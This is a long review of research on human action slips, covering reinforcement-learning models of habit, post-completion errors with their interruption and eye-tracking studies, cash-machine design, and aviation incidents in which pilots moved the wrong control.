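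Planning is more certain early in training because it uses each experience fully at once, whereas stored values pass information about a reward back to earlier steps only gradually. Stored values improve with training, but planning still adds a little error at each step it calculates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after long training a stored value has an error variance of 0.010, and that planning has a variance of 0.003 plus 0.005 for each step it looks ahead. Planning is then more certain for an action one step from the food (0.008) but less certain for an action two steps away (0.013).

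In the rats' task, entering the food tray is one step from the food and pressing the lever is two. This fits the finding that heavily trained rats ignore devaluation when they press the lever but not when they visit the tray, though Daw and colleagues call the evidence on the tray less persuasive. When rats split the same amount of experience between a lever and a chain that bring different foods, their stored values are less reliable, so planning keeps its advantage. This would explain why rats trained with a choice of responses remain goal-directed. The model reproduced each of these patterns in simulations, but Daw and colleagues aimed to match the patterns' general shape and did not fit the model to the rats' response rates.

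In most devaluation experiments on people, a single key press quickly brings a reward, and several cues signal different rewards. In this theory, both features favour planning, which may be one reason those experiments rarely produced a habit. A long commute to the same destination every evening should be much more likely to produce one.

Arbitration can also depend on how much effort planning takes. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain might decide at each step whether further planning is worth the extra time or calories. Suppose the usual route is wrong on one evening in a hundred, and the driver loses 2 units of reward by taking it then. Checking at the junction every evening gains 0.02 units on average, so if a check takes effort equivalent to 0.05 units, not checking is better. The driver then saves effort on 99 evenings but forgets to buy the fish on the other one.

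Under either rule, a capture error happens because the stored value of the usual action is very certain. Years of uneventful journeys home produce that certainty, and deciding at lunchtime to buy fish does not reduce it. The theory does not treat attention as a separate factor, but Daw and colleagues predict that demanding mental tasks will discourage planning, so distraction could make capture errors more likely.

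### A closed café

Suppose someone has lunch at the same café every day, and the stored value of going there is 10. They learn that it has closed, so going there is now worth 0. A second café is worth 2.

Someone who only planned would switch to the second café at once, because its value of 2 is more than the closed café's 0. Someone who relied only on stored values would have to keep visiting the closed café to learn that it was worthless. With a learning rate of 0.1, each wasted trip cuts the stored value by a tenth, to 2.06 after 15 trips and 1.85 after 16. Even with a correct stored value of 2 for the second café, they would need 16 trips to switch. People don't behave like this, so if they use stored values at all, they must combine them with something else.

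Many later models mix planned and stored values, with weights w and 1 − w. Suppose a closed café has a planned value of 0 and a stored value of 10, and a second café, which the person has never visited, has a planned value of 2 and a stored value of 0. The closed café then scores 10(1 − w) and the second scores 2w, so the closed café scores higher whenever w is below 5/6, or about 0.83. At w = 0.9, the scores are 1.0 and 1.8, and the person goes to the second café. If a phone call lowers w to 0.8, the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, and the person walks to the closed café, even though their habit and knowledge haven't changed.

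| Wasted trips so far | Stored value of the closed café | Person goes there if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 0.48 |

Each wasted trip makes the next one less likely, but one or two slips only slightly reduce the attention a person needs to avoid another.

Long practice has little effect in this example. The stored value of a café worth 10 rises from 0 to 6.5 after ten visits and to 9.9 after fifty. Another 450 visits add almost nothing, and the critical weight stays at 0.83. If long practice makes slips more likely in a model of this kind, it must do so mainly by lowering w, for instance because the stored value becomes more certain or planning no longer seems worth the effort.

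### The two-step task

Experimenters usually estimate the weight w with the two-step task. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues gave people a 201-round version in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (2016). In each round, players first chose one of two symbols. One led to a first pair of boxes 70% of the time and a second pair 30% of the time, and the other had the opposite odds. Players then chose a box from the pair that appeared and won either 20 cents or nothing. The chance of winning from each box drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

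Rounds in which an unlikely result brings a win are the most informative. Suppose a player picks symbol A, which usually leads to green boxes, but this time gets blue boxes and wins. Model-free learning raises the value of A, so the player should pick A again, whereas a player who plans should pick B, which leads to the blue boxes more often. If the best blue box is now worth 0.6 and the best green box 0.4, A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and B is worth 0.54.

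The players' choices showed signs of both habit and planning. Players were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but this depended strongly on whether the win had followed a likely or an unlikely result of that choice. Sjoerds and colleagues fitted the mixed model and found an average weight on planning of 0.68.

The task measures how much people use their knowledge of its structure when they learn from recent wins and losses. It does not measure the strength of a well-practised routine, because no choice stays correct long enough to become one. It also gives each person a single weight for the whole session. Explaining the café example requires a weight that drops for a few seconds and then recovers, which an average over 201 rounds would not show.

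### The same people on two tests

Sjoerds and colleagues also gave the same 28 young, highly educated adults a slips-of-action task, with 16 training trials for each of six boxes. On average, participants wrongly responded to 15.8% of the boxes whose contents had lost their value. In a control test, where the researchers told them directly which boxes to leave alone, they still responded to 8.2% of those boxes. About half of the slips may therefore come from a general difficulty withholding responses.

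The comparison included 25 people, after the researchers excluded three who had performed at around chance level in parts of the task. Those who planned more in the two-step task tended to be better at responding selectively to valuable boxes (rank correlation 0.43). But a linear fit explained only about 5% of the variation, and model-free learning was not reliably related to performance on the other task.

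Even the link with planning had little to do with slips. People who planned more responded more often to boxes that were still valuable (correlation 0.48), but hardly less often to worthless ones (−0.12). The sample was so small that the true correlation with slips could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a moderate link is still possible. Visual short-term memory was also related to planning in both tasks and may explain part of the agreement between them.

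Sjoerds and colleagues offer three explanations for the lack of a link between model-free learning and habit. The two tests may measure different things, since one tracks ongoing learning and the other tests associations that people have already learned. Habit may be a default that varies little between people, so that they differ only in planning. Or the people in this sample may have planned too much for habits to show. Sjoerds and colleagues also say that neither task lasts long enough to build a full habit. If any of these explanations is right, a high model-free score in the two-step task poorly predicts how often someone will slip.

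Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation*, tested the link more directly by fitting the update rule for Q to existing data from the training phase of a slips-of-action task, completed by 55 healthy volunteers and 70 people with cocaine addiction. The people with addiction learned more slowly from feedback. Later slips depended partly on addiction and partly on how strongly stored values guided a person's choices, but Lim and colleagues concluded that learning problems were not enough to explain the difference between the groups. The models that fitted the training data best also included a tendency to repeat the previous trial's key press, whatever its value.

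### Habits as repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue against identifying habits with model-free learning, because a model-free system still compares expected rewards, whereas a habit in the strict sense does not depend on them. In their model, doing something in a situation strengthens the tendency to do it there again, whatever the result. The model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation. It also reproduces the effect of different reward schedules on how fast habits form, presumably because the schedule affects how consistently an animal repeats the action.

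In a simple rule of this kind, each repetition moves a habit's strength a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. If going to the closed café has a strength of 0.9 and the fraction is a tenth, 16 wasted trips raise the strength to 0.98, whereas they would cut a stored value from 10 to 1.9. The two theories therefore predict opposite effects of making a slip, and they also differ on how to break a habit. If habits depend on value, learning that an outcome has become worse should be enough to change them. If they do not, people have to relearn the behaviour itself, as Shenhav explained in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019).

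The theory of habits as repetition fits slips in which the intruding act has never been worth much, such as opening a familiar cupboard for no reason. It can also explain why someone might take the same wrong turning two days in a row despite being annoyed the first time. It fits Nebe and colleagues' finding that frequently choosing an option made later choices of it more habitual, independently of how rewarding it had been. It fits less well with Molinero and colleagues' finding that people could withhold a response to a frequent cue as easily as to a rarer one, unless both habits had reached nearly full strength.

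Repetition alone does not explain why a driver who intends to stop at the fish shop does so one evening but drives straight home on another, since the habit is about equally strong both times. Like the theory that habits depend on stored values, the theory that they depend on repetition needs a separate goal-directed system that sometimes fails.

### Habits as chunks of action

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, suggest that a habit is a sequence of actions that people select and run as a single unit. In their example, someone decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. This decision triggers the habit of walking to the crossing point, looking left and crossing. The steps run in order without waiting for feedback, and goal-directed control resumes on the other side. In the theory of Daw and colleagues, by contrast, arbitration between goal-directed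 and habitual control happens at every step.

The two theories predict different second choices in a two-step task. Suppose someone presses the left key, gets a red slot machine, presses the right key and wins. Next time they press the left key again but get a blue machine. The win on the red machine is no evidence about which key is better on the blue one, but if left-then-right has become a chunk, they should press the right key anyway.

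In an experiment in which 15 people each completed 270 trials, people who repeated their first key press after a win were more likely to repeat the second one too, even on a different machine. A simulation that chose each step separately did not produce this pattern. A general preference for the winning key would not explain it either, because a win had no such effect when people changed their first choice.

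Some of what the two-step task counts as model-free learning could therefore come from chunks, because repeating a successful pair of key presses also repeats the first choice. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports that chunks cannot account for all of it. In an altered version of the task, people seemed to use model-free learning and action sequences at the same time. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a later statement of the chunk theory, argues that the theory also explains the data with fewer arbitrary assumptions, because the goal-directed system selects habits and does not compete with them.

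The chunk theory may explain why people stop pressing for a worthless reward but still slip when a step in a sequence changes. The goal-directed system chooses the whole sequence for its end result, so it can drop the sequence when that result loses its value, but it does not re-evaluate the steps inside. Someone who crosses the road in a country where traffic comes from the other side will want to get across safely and still look the wrong way. Grundmann and colleagues' participants similarly kept pressing the next key in a sequence after the experimenters had left out a step.

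The theory also fits James's diner, who carried on undressing once he had started. It would explain Norman's drive if driving the stretch of road before and after the junction had become one chunk. The driver would then have had no decision to make at the junction, so his intention to turn could not take effect. Steering and braking need constant feedback, so the chunk must consist of larger steps such as "carry on to the roundabout".

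Chunks explain less well why people lose their place. A sequence that runs in a fixed order without feedback should not skip a step in the middle, as Reason's diarists often did, or start again from an earlier one. A model like Botvinick and Plaut's, in which the record of progress can become corrupted, explains those errors more easily.

### Repetition with a limited memory

What looks like model-free learning could also be the combined effect of other processes. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested this with seven datasets covering 594 people, including children, older adults and people with schizophrenia. In the main task, participants learned which of three keys went with each picture. Each block had between two and six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times. Participants could hold the answers for two or three pictures in working memory,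 the small amount of information a person keeps actively in mind, but not for six, so they had to rely more on a slower process.

Each picture had two wrong keys, and Collins looked at which one people chose when they made an error. If the slow process learned from reward, people should avoid the wrong key they had tried more often. They did so when a block had few pictures. But in four of the five datasets with six-picture blocks, past failures no longer made people avoid a key in those blocks. In two datasets, people even tended, late in learning, to repeat the wrong key they had pressed more often.

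The model that fitted best in every dataset combined two processes. Working memory learned from success and failure, but it held little and forgot quickly. A slower process strengthened whichever key a person pressed for a picture, equally after right and wrong answers. In simulations, the slower process performed at chance on its own. Working memory steered early choices towards the right answers, and repetition turned those choices into a reliable routine. The result looked much like learning from reward, although the slower process never stored a value.

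Other recent work also casts doubt on the gradual updating of stored values. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the assumption that a few gradually updated numbers summarise a person's past rewards. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes programs, found using AI, that predict people's choices among four options. In these programs, the latest reward replaced the old value of the option a person had just chosen. That corresponds to a learning rate of 1, at which the closed café would lose its whole stored value after one wasted trip.

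Collins notes that a model combining working memory, habit and reward learning fitted worse but could reproduce the same errors, and that reward learning might matter more in other tasks. Her participants also learned new pictures in every block, so she measured habits as they formed, and these may differ from habits that have lasted for years.

In this model, distraction can cause everyday slips. The intention to buy fish is a recent, fragile item in working memory, and a conversation in the car may push it out. The driver then follows the routine that years of repetition have strengthened. But distracting people with a photograph did not increase their slips in the joystick experiment by Wood, Seabrooke and Mitchell. The model also does little to explain a slip on a quiet evening when the driver had nothing else to remember, unless time alone is enough to make the driver forget.

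### Mixing without an arbitrator

None of the models described so far explains what lowers the weight on planning at a particular moment. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, try to do without an arbitrator. In their model, evidence from habits and goals feeds into a single choice process over time. In models of this type, the person acts once the evidence for one option is strong enough. If evidence from habit arrives sooner, time pressure should favour the habit, as it did when people had to respond quickly to the Phoenician letters. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, use the same network for a simulated robot's habitual and goal-directed behaviour, which differ only in the information about the goal. A slip in such a system would be an ordinary action performed after that information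 was lost.

Neither practice nor reward explains slips that involve the wrong object. James Reason put cat food in the teapot, which he had never practised or been rewarded for. The models choose among complete actions, whereas his slip combined the movement from one task with the container from another. A schema that specifies the movement but leaves the object open explains this better.

Norman's case of the man who dialled a room number instead of the secretary's telephone number, which he knew very well, is also difficult for these models to explain. Both stored value and repetition favoured her number. If he was thinking about the room number, a model could treat it as a stronger cue, but this explanation would be post hoc and have the same weakness as Norman's.

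## Experiments on forgetting the last step after the goal is reached

People can also slip without another routine taking over. In a post-completion error, someone reaches the main goal of a task but leaves out a remaining step. For example, a bank customer takes the cash but leaves the card in the machine, or an office worker takes the copies but leaves the original on the copier glass. Both know the step is part of the task, so their plan was sound.

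A customer who takes the cash but leaves the card has done everything correctly and stopped one step too soon, so nothing has to intrude as it does in a capture error. Lack of practice does not explain the error well either, since a regular customer has collected the card about as often as the cash. The step seems to be easy to forget because it comes last.

In *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, Ratwani and Trafton (2011) describe an accident from January 2005. An American construction crew finished its day's work on a railway line and forgot to return the main-line switch to its normal position. A freight train carrying chlorine ran onto the wrong track and hit a standing train, killing nine people.

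### A finished goal and a full memory

Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, tried to explain why people make this error often but not every time. They proposed that a main goal supplies activation to the steps that serve it until the person reaches the goal. Any remaining step then has only the activation it has left, and the person forgets the step if that falls below a threshold. Norman had already described intentions that lose activation, but this theory also explains why the loss would come when the person reaches the goal.

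Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step needs an activation of 0.5 to be carried out. At a cash machine, collecting the card has an activation of 0.6 on its own and gets another 0.4 from the unmet goal of getting cash. When the cash arrives, the activation drops from 1.0 to 0.6, and the customer still takes the card. If the customer is also trying to remember a phone number, which takes away 0.2, the activation is 0.8 before the cash arrives but only 0.4 afterwards, and the customer leaves the card behind. The error requires both a finished goal and a competing demand on memory, so the same person at the same machine makes it on some days and not on others.

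*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes a computer game that Byrne and Bovair used to test this. Players destroyed enemy ships by following a fixed procedure. They had to switch on a tracker before firing and switch it off once the ship was destroyed, and leaving it on counted as a post-completion error. Some players also had to remember letters while they played. Players with a high working-memory capacity and no letters to remember left the tracker on about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for low-capacity players who had to remember letters. High-capacity players with letters and low-capacity players without them did not differ significantly.

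The results fit the idea that people forget the step when they have too much else in mind. They are weaker evidence that reaching the goal withdraws the activation, because a memory load could make people forget steps anywhere in a procedure. Li and colleagues point out that the early studies counted errors only at the last step, which makes it hard to tell whether that step was especially easy to forget.

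### Interruptions just before the last step

Li and colleagues therefore counted errors at every step of a new task. They based their predictions on Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton's theory of memory for goals, in which the most active goal directs what a person does and every goal's activation fades with time. A goal regains activation when the person thinks of it or meets a cue they have learned to connect with it. The cue can be external, such as the beep of a ticket machine returning change, or it can be the step they have just completed. Each step then prompts the next, much as in James's chain.

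The theory predicts that an interruption will do the most harm just before the last step, because it separates that step from the one that normally prompts it. After an earlier interruption, a person who finds their place again still performs the second-to-last step, which prompts the last.

In the task, people ran a doughnut machine on a computer screen. They set up five compartments in a fixed order, activating each with a selector beforehand. The settings disappeared after each compartment, so nothing on the screen showed how far they had got. They then started the machine, read and dismissed a report of how many doughnuts they had made, and clicked a button to clean the machine. Meanwhile, a flashing signal told them to collect the next order from a second computer, placed at a right angle to the first. Turning to the second computer without cleaning the machine was a post-completion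 error.

In some of the 11 orders, the screen switched without warning to mental arithmetic for 75 seconds. The table shows the average error rates for the 31 people included in the first experiment's analysis.

| Error | Interruption just before the step | Interruption earlier in the task | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleaning the machine | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Choosing the wrong compartment next | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
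| Choosing the right compartment but not activating it | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

As predicted, an interruption just before cleaning more than tripled the error rate, while an earlier interruption made no difference. Interruptions in the middle of the task also made people lose their place, and the effect was about as large. Losing a prompt therefore explains why interruptions matter, but not what is special about the last step.

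In orders without interruptions, people forgot to clean about 14 times as often as they chose the wrong compartment. Byrne and Bovair's theory explains this difference, because cleaning comes after the goal is reached and choosing a compartment comes before. But at the last step, the report on the doughnuts also falsely signalled that the task was over, and the flashing signal drew people towards the next task. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these cues from the loss of activation that the theory proposes.

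People forgot to activate the first compartment on about a third of orders, twice the overall rate at which they forgot to clean. Li and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that people may have more to hold in mind at the start of an order, but they did not test the idea.

In a second experiment, which analysed data from 34 people, the machine needed cleaning on only a third of orders, and a message at the start of the order said so. On those orders, people forgot to clean the machine 41% of the time when they were interrupted just before the cleaning step, 18% when they were interrupted earlier and 24% when they were not interrupted. Li and colleagues attribute the higher rates than in the first experiment to a weaker link between the last two steps, because people had practised cleaning less, and to the added burden of remembering the message.

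These errors look more like capture than those in the first experiment. Most orders now ended without cleaning, so cleaning was a departure from the usual course. People skipped required cleaning 27% of the time overall and cleaned unnecessarily on 11% of the other orders, so errors towards the usual course were more than twice as common as errors away from it. This fits the strong-but-wrong pattern, though forgetting the message would also produce more omissions than unnecessary cleaning.

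### Predicting the error from eye movements

If people forget the last step because nothing prompts it, they should often fail to look at the button for it. Ratwani and Trafton used this idea to predict the error before it happened. They and a colleague had already built a formula based on people's eye movements after the second-to-last step. It estimates the chance of an error from whether the person has looked at the final button and how many fixations, or eye pauses, they have made so far. The number of fixations represents how long the goal has been fading.

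Each fixation adds 0.63 to the log odds of an error, and a look at the final button subtracts 5.7, so one look offsets about nine fixations. The estimated risk of error passes 75% on the second fixation if the person has not looked at the button, and on about the eleventh if they have.

Ratwani and Trafton checked the formula on two tasks, with 15-second interruptions on half the orders. In the first, adapted from the doughnut task, people processed orders for ships. A warning at 75% risk would have caught 15 of the 18 post-completion errors and raised false alarms on 11 of 208 correct actions. In the second, a share-trading task with a better screen layout, the same formula without adjustment would have caught 25 of 27 errors and raised false alarms on 37 of 365 correct actions.

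They then used the formula while people processed ship orders. When the estimated risk of forgetting the last step reached 75%, a large red arrow appeared and pointed to the final button. The 15 people with the arrow left out the last step on 1.7% of orders, compared with 9.4% for 15 people without it. The arrow group knew beforehand that an arrow might appear, which alone could have made them more careful. However, the arrow appeared on 13.9% of their orders, which was not reliably different from the other group's error rate, so they probably still came close to forgetting about as often as the other group forgot.

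Such warnings would be less useful in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. In the share-trading data, 37 of the 62 warnings would have been false alarms. If people forgot the step only once in 100 times and the formula performed equally well, about 11 in 12 warnings would be false, and people might learn to ignore them.

The arrow also appeared at the right time. Li and colleagues report that in Chung and Byrne's 2008 version of the spaceship game, a cue shown just before the player had to switch off the tracker eliminated the error, while a cue that appeared earlier and stayed in place had no reliable effect. This fits Norman's prediction about the timing of reminders.

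### Praise, retraining and redesign

According to a summary by Li and colleagues, Byrne and Davis compared several remedies in the spaceship game in 2006. They praised players who did well, told others when they did badly, retrained some and gave others more practice. Errors fell over the sessions in every group, but praise, criticism and retraining reduced them no more than practice alone. The error disappeared only in a version of the game that made players switch off the tracker before they could complete the task.

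Motivation probably did little because the players were already willing to switch off the tracker, and people cannot try harder at a step they have forgotten. In the redesigned game, players reached the step while they were still working towards the goal, so on Byrne and Bovair's account the goal still helped them remember it. The sign that they had finished now appeared only after they had done every step.

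The redesign also made the step compulsory, which may matter as much as its new position. In the doughnut task, people sometimes forgot to activate a compartment partway through an order, before they reached the main goal. Moving a step earlier might therefore make people forget it less often, but they cannot leave it out if the task will not continue without it.

Some last steps cannot come earlier in the task. Ratwani and Trafton give the example of doctors who enter a prescription on a computer and forget to log out, so that a later order may go to the wrong patient. Doctors cannot log out before entering the prescription, and railway staff who change the direction of a switch can only report the change after they have made it.

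In *A behavioral intervention for reducing post-completion errors in a safety-critical system*, McDonald (2014) tested a reminder for the railway case. In a realistic train-yard simulator, 28 students worked one block of tasks as usual and another with an extra task designed to remind them of the last step. The extra task reduced post-completion errors by an average of 65%, but the remaining errors could still put a train on the wrong track.

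### Cash machines that return the card first

Many cash machines used to hand over the money before returning the card. Most now hold the money until the customer has taken the card. This is a forcing function, a design that blocks the next step until the person has done the required one. *A Note on Formal User Modelling in User Interface Design* (Breen, 2010) explains why the new order works. Customers come for the cash, and they need to recover the card only because the machine required it.

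*Practical Poka Yoke* (2018), a Quality and Innovation blog post on error-proof design, reports Zimmerman and Bridger's 2000 comparison of returning the card before and after the cash. When the card was returned first, withdrawals were at least 22% quicker and nobody lost a card. This order did not depend on customers being careful.

Changes in card technology have also affected the problem. Customers who swiped their cards kept hold of them, so they were unlikely to leave them behind. *Don't Forget Your ATM Card!*, a page on a site about mistake-proofing, includes a comment that machines now have to hold a card to read its chip, so it matters again whether the card or the cash comes out first. According to CashEssentials' *An ATM with a Human Touch*, French rules require machines to return the card before the cash.

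Customers can forget the cash too. ATM Marketplace's *Forgotten ATM cash* (2017) reports that British banks were thought to owe refunds to thousands of people who had left money in machines between 2006 and 2011. We can't tell how common the error was without the number of withdrawals. Customers who use their cards for many other purposes may treat the return of the card as the sign that they have finished. If so, returning the card before the cash removes one false sign of completion but creates a weaker one.

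Designers can look for such errors before they build a machine. Breen describes how Paul Curzon and Ann Blandford modelled a vending machine that took a £1 coin and gave a 50p chocolate bar and 50p change, with a separate button for each. They combined the machine with a simple model of a customer who wants chocolate and may leave after getting it. They used proof software to try to show that customers always end up with as much value as they started with. The proof failed because a customer could leave without the change, and it succeeded after they redesigned the machine to give the change first.

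Breen objects that the model contains only the order of events. If the machine dropped the chocolate and the change at the same time into neighbouring trays, a customer reaching for one would see the other and would be unlikely to leave it. A designer who relied on the model might never think of this solution.

### How far the results reach

These experiments were designed to produce errors. Li and colleagues cleared the settings from the screen, and Ratwani and Trafton did the same so that people couldn't see how far they had got. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday life. If customers forgot their bank cards at the 8.6% rate found in the doughnut task without interruptions, they would leave a card behind after about one withdrawal in twelve.

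Training also makes a large difference to the rates. Ratwani and Trafton required people to complete two orders in a row without a post-completion error before the ship experiment began. On orders without interruptions, those people forgot the last step only 0.6% of the time, even though the task closely resembled the doughnut task. But they were not called away to a second computer, so training may not account for the whole difference. Training could make these errors much rarer even if, as McDonald states, it cannot eliminate them.

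The eye-movement formula performed somewhat better under natural conditions. When Ratwani and Trafton left people's progress visible on the screen, it still identified more than 87% of the errors. Across four experiments, it identified nine of the 11 errors that happened without an interruption just before the last step. The small total shows how rare the error is when nobody provokes it. Ratwani and Trafton do not expect the formula to work for people who skip or repeat a step in the middle of a task, because those people have lost their place rather than simply forgotten a goal.

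Interruptions did not increase every kind of omission. In the doughnut task, people forgot to activate a compartment no more often just after an interruption than at other times. Li and colleagues suggest that people remember this kind of step differently. Setting up the compartments in order is part of making doughnuts, and each one prompts the next. Activating a compartment is only a requirement of this machine, and people may have to recall it deliberately each time.

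This makes the bank card hard to classify. Collecting the card comes after the goal is reached, like cleaning the doughnut machine, but it is also a step the cash machine requires, like activating a compartment. A customer might forget it because the goal no longer supports that step once they have the cash, or because collecting a card was never part of getting cash.

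## Incident reports: practised operators and changed equipment

In laboratory experiments, people slip on tasks they learned hours or days earlier. Accident investigators study people who have done the same work for years. The equipment often records what these people did, so investigators' reports, unlike diaries, can include speeds, timings and sometimes voices.

### A rejected take-off at Gatwick

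On 28 June 2024, a Boeing 777 with 347 people on board was accelerating for take-off at London Gatwick when the co-pilot, who was flying, unintentionally pulled back the thrust levers. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch classed this as an action slip in its report, *Boeing 777-236, G-VIIT* (2025). The aviation news site FlightGlobal identified the airline as British Airways.

Every take-off has a decision speed, called V1. Until the aircraft reaches V1, the pilot flying keeps a hand on the thrust levers, ready to stop. Beyond V1, the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway but can take off even if an engine fails, so the pilot takes the hand off the levers.

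At Gatwick, V1 was 160 knots and the speed for lifting the nose was 161. When an automatic voice called V1, the co-pilot should have taken his left hand off the thrust levers while preparing to pull back the control column with his right. Instead, he pulled the levers back with his left hand, just as the commander called "rotate". He said aloud that he had made an error and pushed the levers forward again. He then worried about adding thrust further along the runway when he could not know how much performance he had lost. About two seconds after the first pull, at roughly 162 knots, he deliberately pulled the levers back and abandoned the take-off.

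The aircraft reached 167 knots and stopped short of the end of the runway. Firefighters put out a fire in the right-hand brakes, and nobody was hurt. Conditions were favourable, with a dry runway, an 11-knot headwind and an aircraft about 20 tonnes below its maximum take-off weight.

The co-pilot had flown 6,156 hours, 2,700 of them on the 777. He was returning from annual leave and had last flown two weeks earlier. He said he was well rested and could not explain what he had done.

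The investigators looked for anything that might have primed the co-pilot to make the wrong movement, but found no obvious cause. All of his commercial flying had been in the right-hand seat, so he had not recently changed seats. Such a change could have primed him, because a pilot in the left-hand seat works the thrust levers with the right hand and the column with the left, the reverse of the right-hand seat. He had not recently changed aircraft type, nor had he recently practised landings or rejected take-offs in a simulator.

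This makes it doubtful that the incident was a capture error. The AAIB notes that the movement resembled part of a landing or a rejected take-off. Airline pilots rarely reject a take-off, so that routine is much weaker than the normal one. The co-pilot had closed the levers on every landing, but he had also let go of them on every normal take-off, so the landing movement was not clearly better practised. The slip looks more like what Reason called an interference error, in which two parts of one task get mixed up. The co-pilot had to let go with one hand and pull with the other at almost the same moment, and he pulled with the wrong hand.

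The AAIB suggests that pilots mentally rehearse routine parts of a flight, especially after time off. This is sensible advice, but a single incident cannot show that the two weeks of leave contributed, and many pilots take off normally after leave.

### Raising the flaps instead of the wheels

Pilots also slip by moving the wrong lever. The Gatwick report cites an earlier AAIB report, *DHC-8-402, G-JEDU* (2019), about a Dash 8 turboprop that left Düsseldorf on 16 July 2018 with 81 people on board. Shortly after take-off, the commander called for the landing gear to come up, but the co-pilot instead raised the wing flaps, which provide extra lift at low speed when extended.

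The commander did not notice immediately. The sun was in his eyes, and the aircraft still climbed well because he had used more power than many take-offs require. He thought he might have heard the co-pilot mention flaps, but another routine call had just ended and he assumed he had misheard.

The airline's procedures gave each lever its own spoken response. If the commander correctly heard the co-pilot announce the flaps while moving the flap lever, the co-pilot had probably started the whole flap routine. If the co-pilot instead said "gear up", he was following the correct routine but moved the wrong lever. Which happened is unclear because the commander was unsure what he heard.

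Pilots raise the gear and the flaps on nearly every flight, normally the gear first, so the flap routine is no better practised than the gear routine. The AAIB suggested that the slip may have occurred because pilots expect to do both during that phase of flight. In Norman's terms, both schemas would have been active, and the flap schema ran too early.

The consequences depend on height and speed. FlightGlobal describes an easyJet A319 on which a pilot made the same slip. The aircraft sank from about 440 feet to 378 feet before it climbed away. In 2003, a Learjet co-pilot raised the flaps while the aircraft was circling at low altitude for a second landing attempt. The aircraft stalled and hit a house, killing both people on board.

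Operators cannot always undo a slip, even when they notice it quickly. In the incident described in the AAIB's *Airbus A320-214, G-EZTZ* (2016), the pilot immediately moved the flap lever back, but the flaps kept retracting. On that aircraft, moving the lever back one position in flight extends the slats on the front of the wing but does not normally extend the flaps.

### Does thinking about an error cause it?

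In some of these cases, investigators found something that could have primed the pilot. The clearest example is the AAIB's *Airbus A300B4-605R, G-MAJS, 26 July 2011*. A fault after engine start had forced the co-pilot to move the slat and flap lever several times, and the pilots had mentally rehearsed what they would do if the fault returned during take-off. Once airborne, the co-pilot meant to raise the gear but moved the flap lever, and the stall warning operated twice before the aircraft reached its normal climbing speed. This is closer to capture than the Dash 8 incident because recent use had made the intruding action more likely, as it did for Norman's card player, who counted pages up to jack, queen and king.

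Other cases are harder to interpret. The crew in the AAIB's *Airbus A319-111, G-EZEW* (2017) had spent part of the morning discussing another crew's flap error at the same airport, and the commander was still thinking about it when they made a flap error themselves. Another pilot at the same airline made the slip shortly after training designed to prevent it. The Dash 8's operator was reluctant to warn its pilots about the error because it feared causing more of them. British Airways was similarly cautious about publicising particular incidents, although it had issued a general notice on moving controls four days before the Gatwick take-off.

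These cases are weak evidence that discussion causes the slip, because nobody counted the crews who discussed it and then moved the right lever. The AAIB's Dash 8 report lists five aircraft from the A319 crew's airline with such errors between 2016 and 2018, and pilots suspected priming in two of them. As a hypothetical example, if 40% of that airline's crews had recently discussed or trained for the error, about two of the five cases would involve such crews by chance alone. If only 4% had, those crews would have made the error about 16 times as often as the others. Judging whether warnings are dangerous would require the real percentage.

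Investigators also look for priming only after a slip. At Liverpool in June 2018, a commander raised the flaps instead of the gear, and the AAIB (2019) could not determine why. Every pilot has recently thought about or handled something, and the more questions an investigator asks, the more likely they are to find something that resembles the error.

### Fitts and Jones's pilots

Pilots were confusing the same two levers in the 1940s. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at the American air force's laboratory at Wright Field, and Richard Jones studied 460 errors pilots had made with aircraft controls. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), they collected the errors in 1947 through interviews and written reports. They concluded that much of what people called pilot error happened because pilots didn't work the way designers assumed.

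A post-war newspaper article, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, summarises an air force study that appears to be this one. In half of the errors, the pilot used the wrong control. Nearly a fifth were adjustments made too far, not far enough or too slowly, and nearly a fifth were things the pilot forgot to do. In most of the rest, the pilot moved a control the wrong way or by accident.

About a fifth of the errors involved the handles that controlled engine power. Pilots had to use these in a fixed order to increase power and in reverse order to reduce it, but few aircraft had the handles arranged in that order. In one error in eight, pilots confused the flap control with the wheel control. The two controls were usually close together and sometimes the same shape. Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, told the newspaper that all cockpits should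 have the same layout and that pilots needed more training.

Fitts and Jones also collected 270 errors in reading instruments, which they reported in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). They asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or watched someone else make, accepted only factual, first-hand accounts, and kept them anonymous. Pilots mistook one instrument for another, or failed to find the right one, in 13% of these errors, whereas they used the wrong control in half of the control errors. Forgetting accounted for only 4% of the instrument errors. Misreading a dial and moving the wrong lever therefore seem to be largely different problems.

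Like Norman's collection, this one favours memorable errors, and pilots killed by their errors could not describe them. The proportions therefore show which errors surviving pilots remembered, not how often each kind occurred. Anonymity did remove one strong reason to hide errors.

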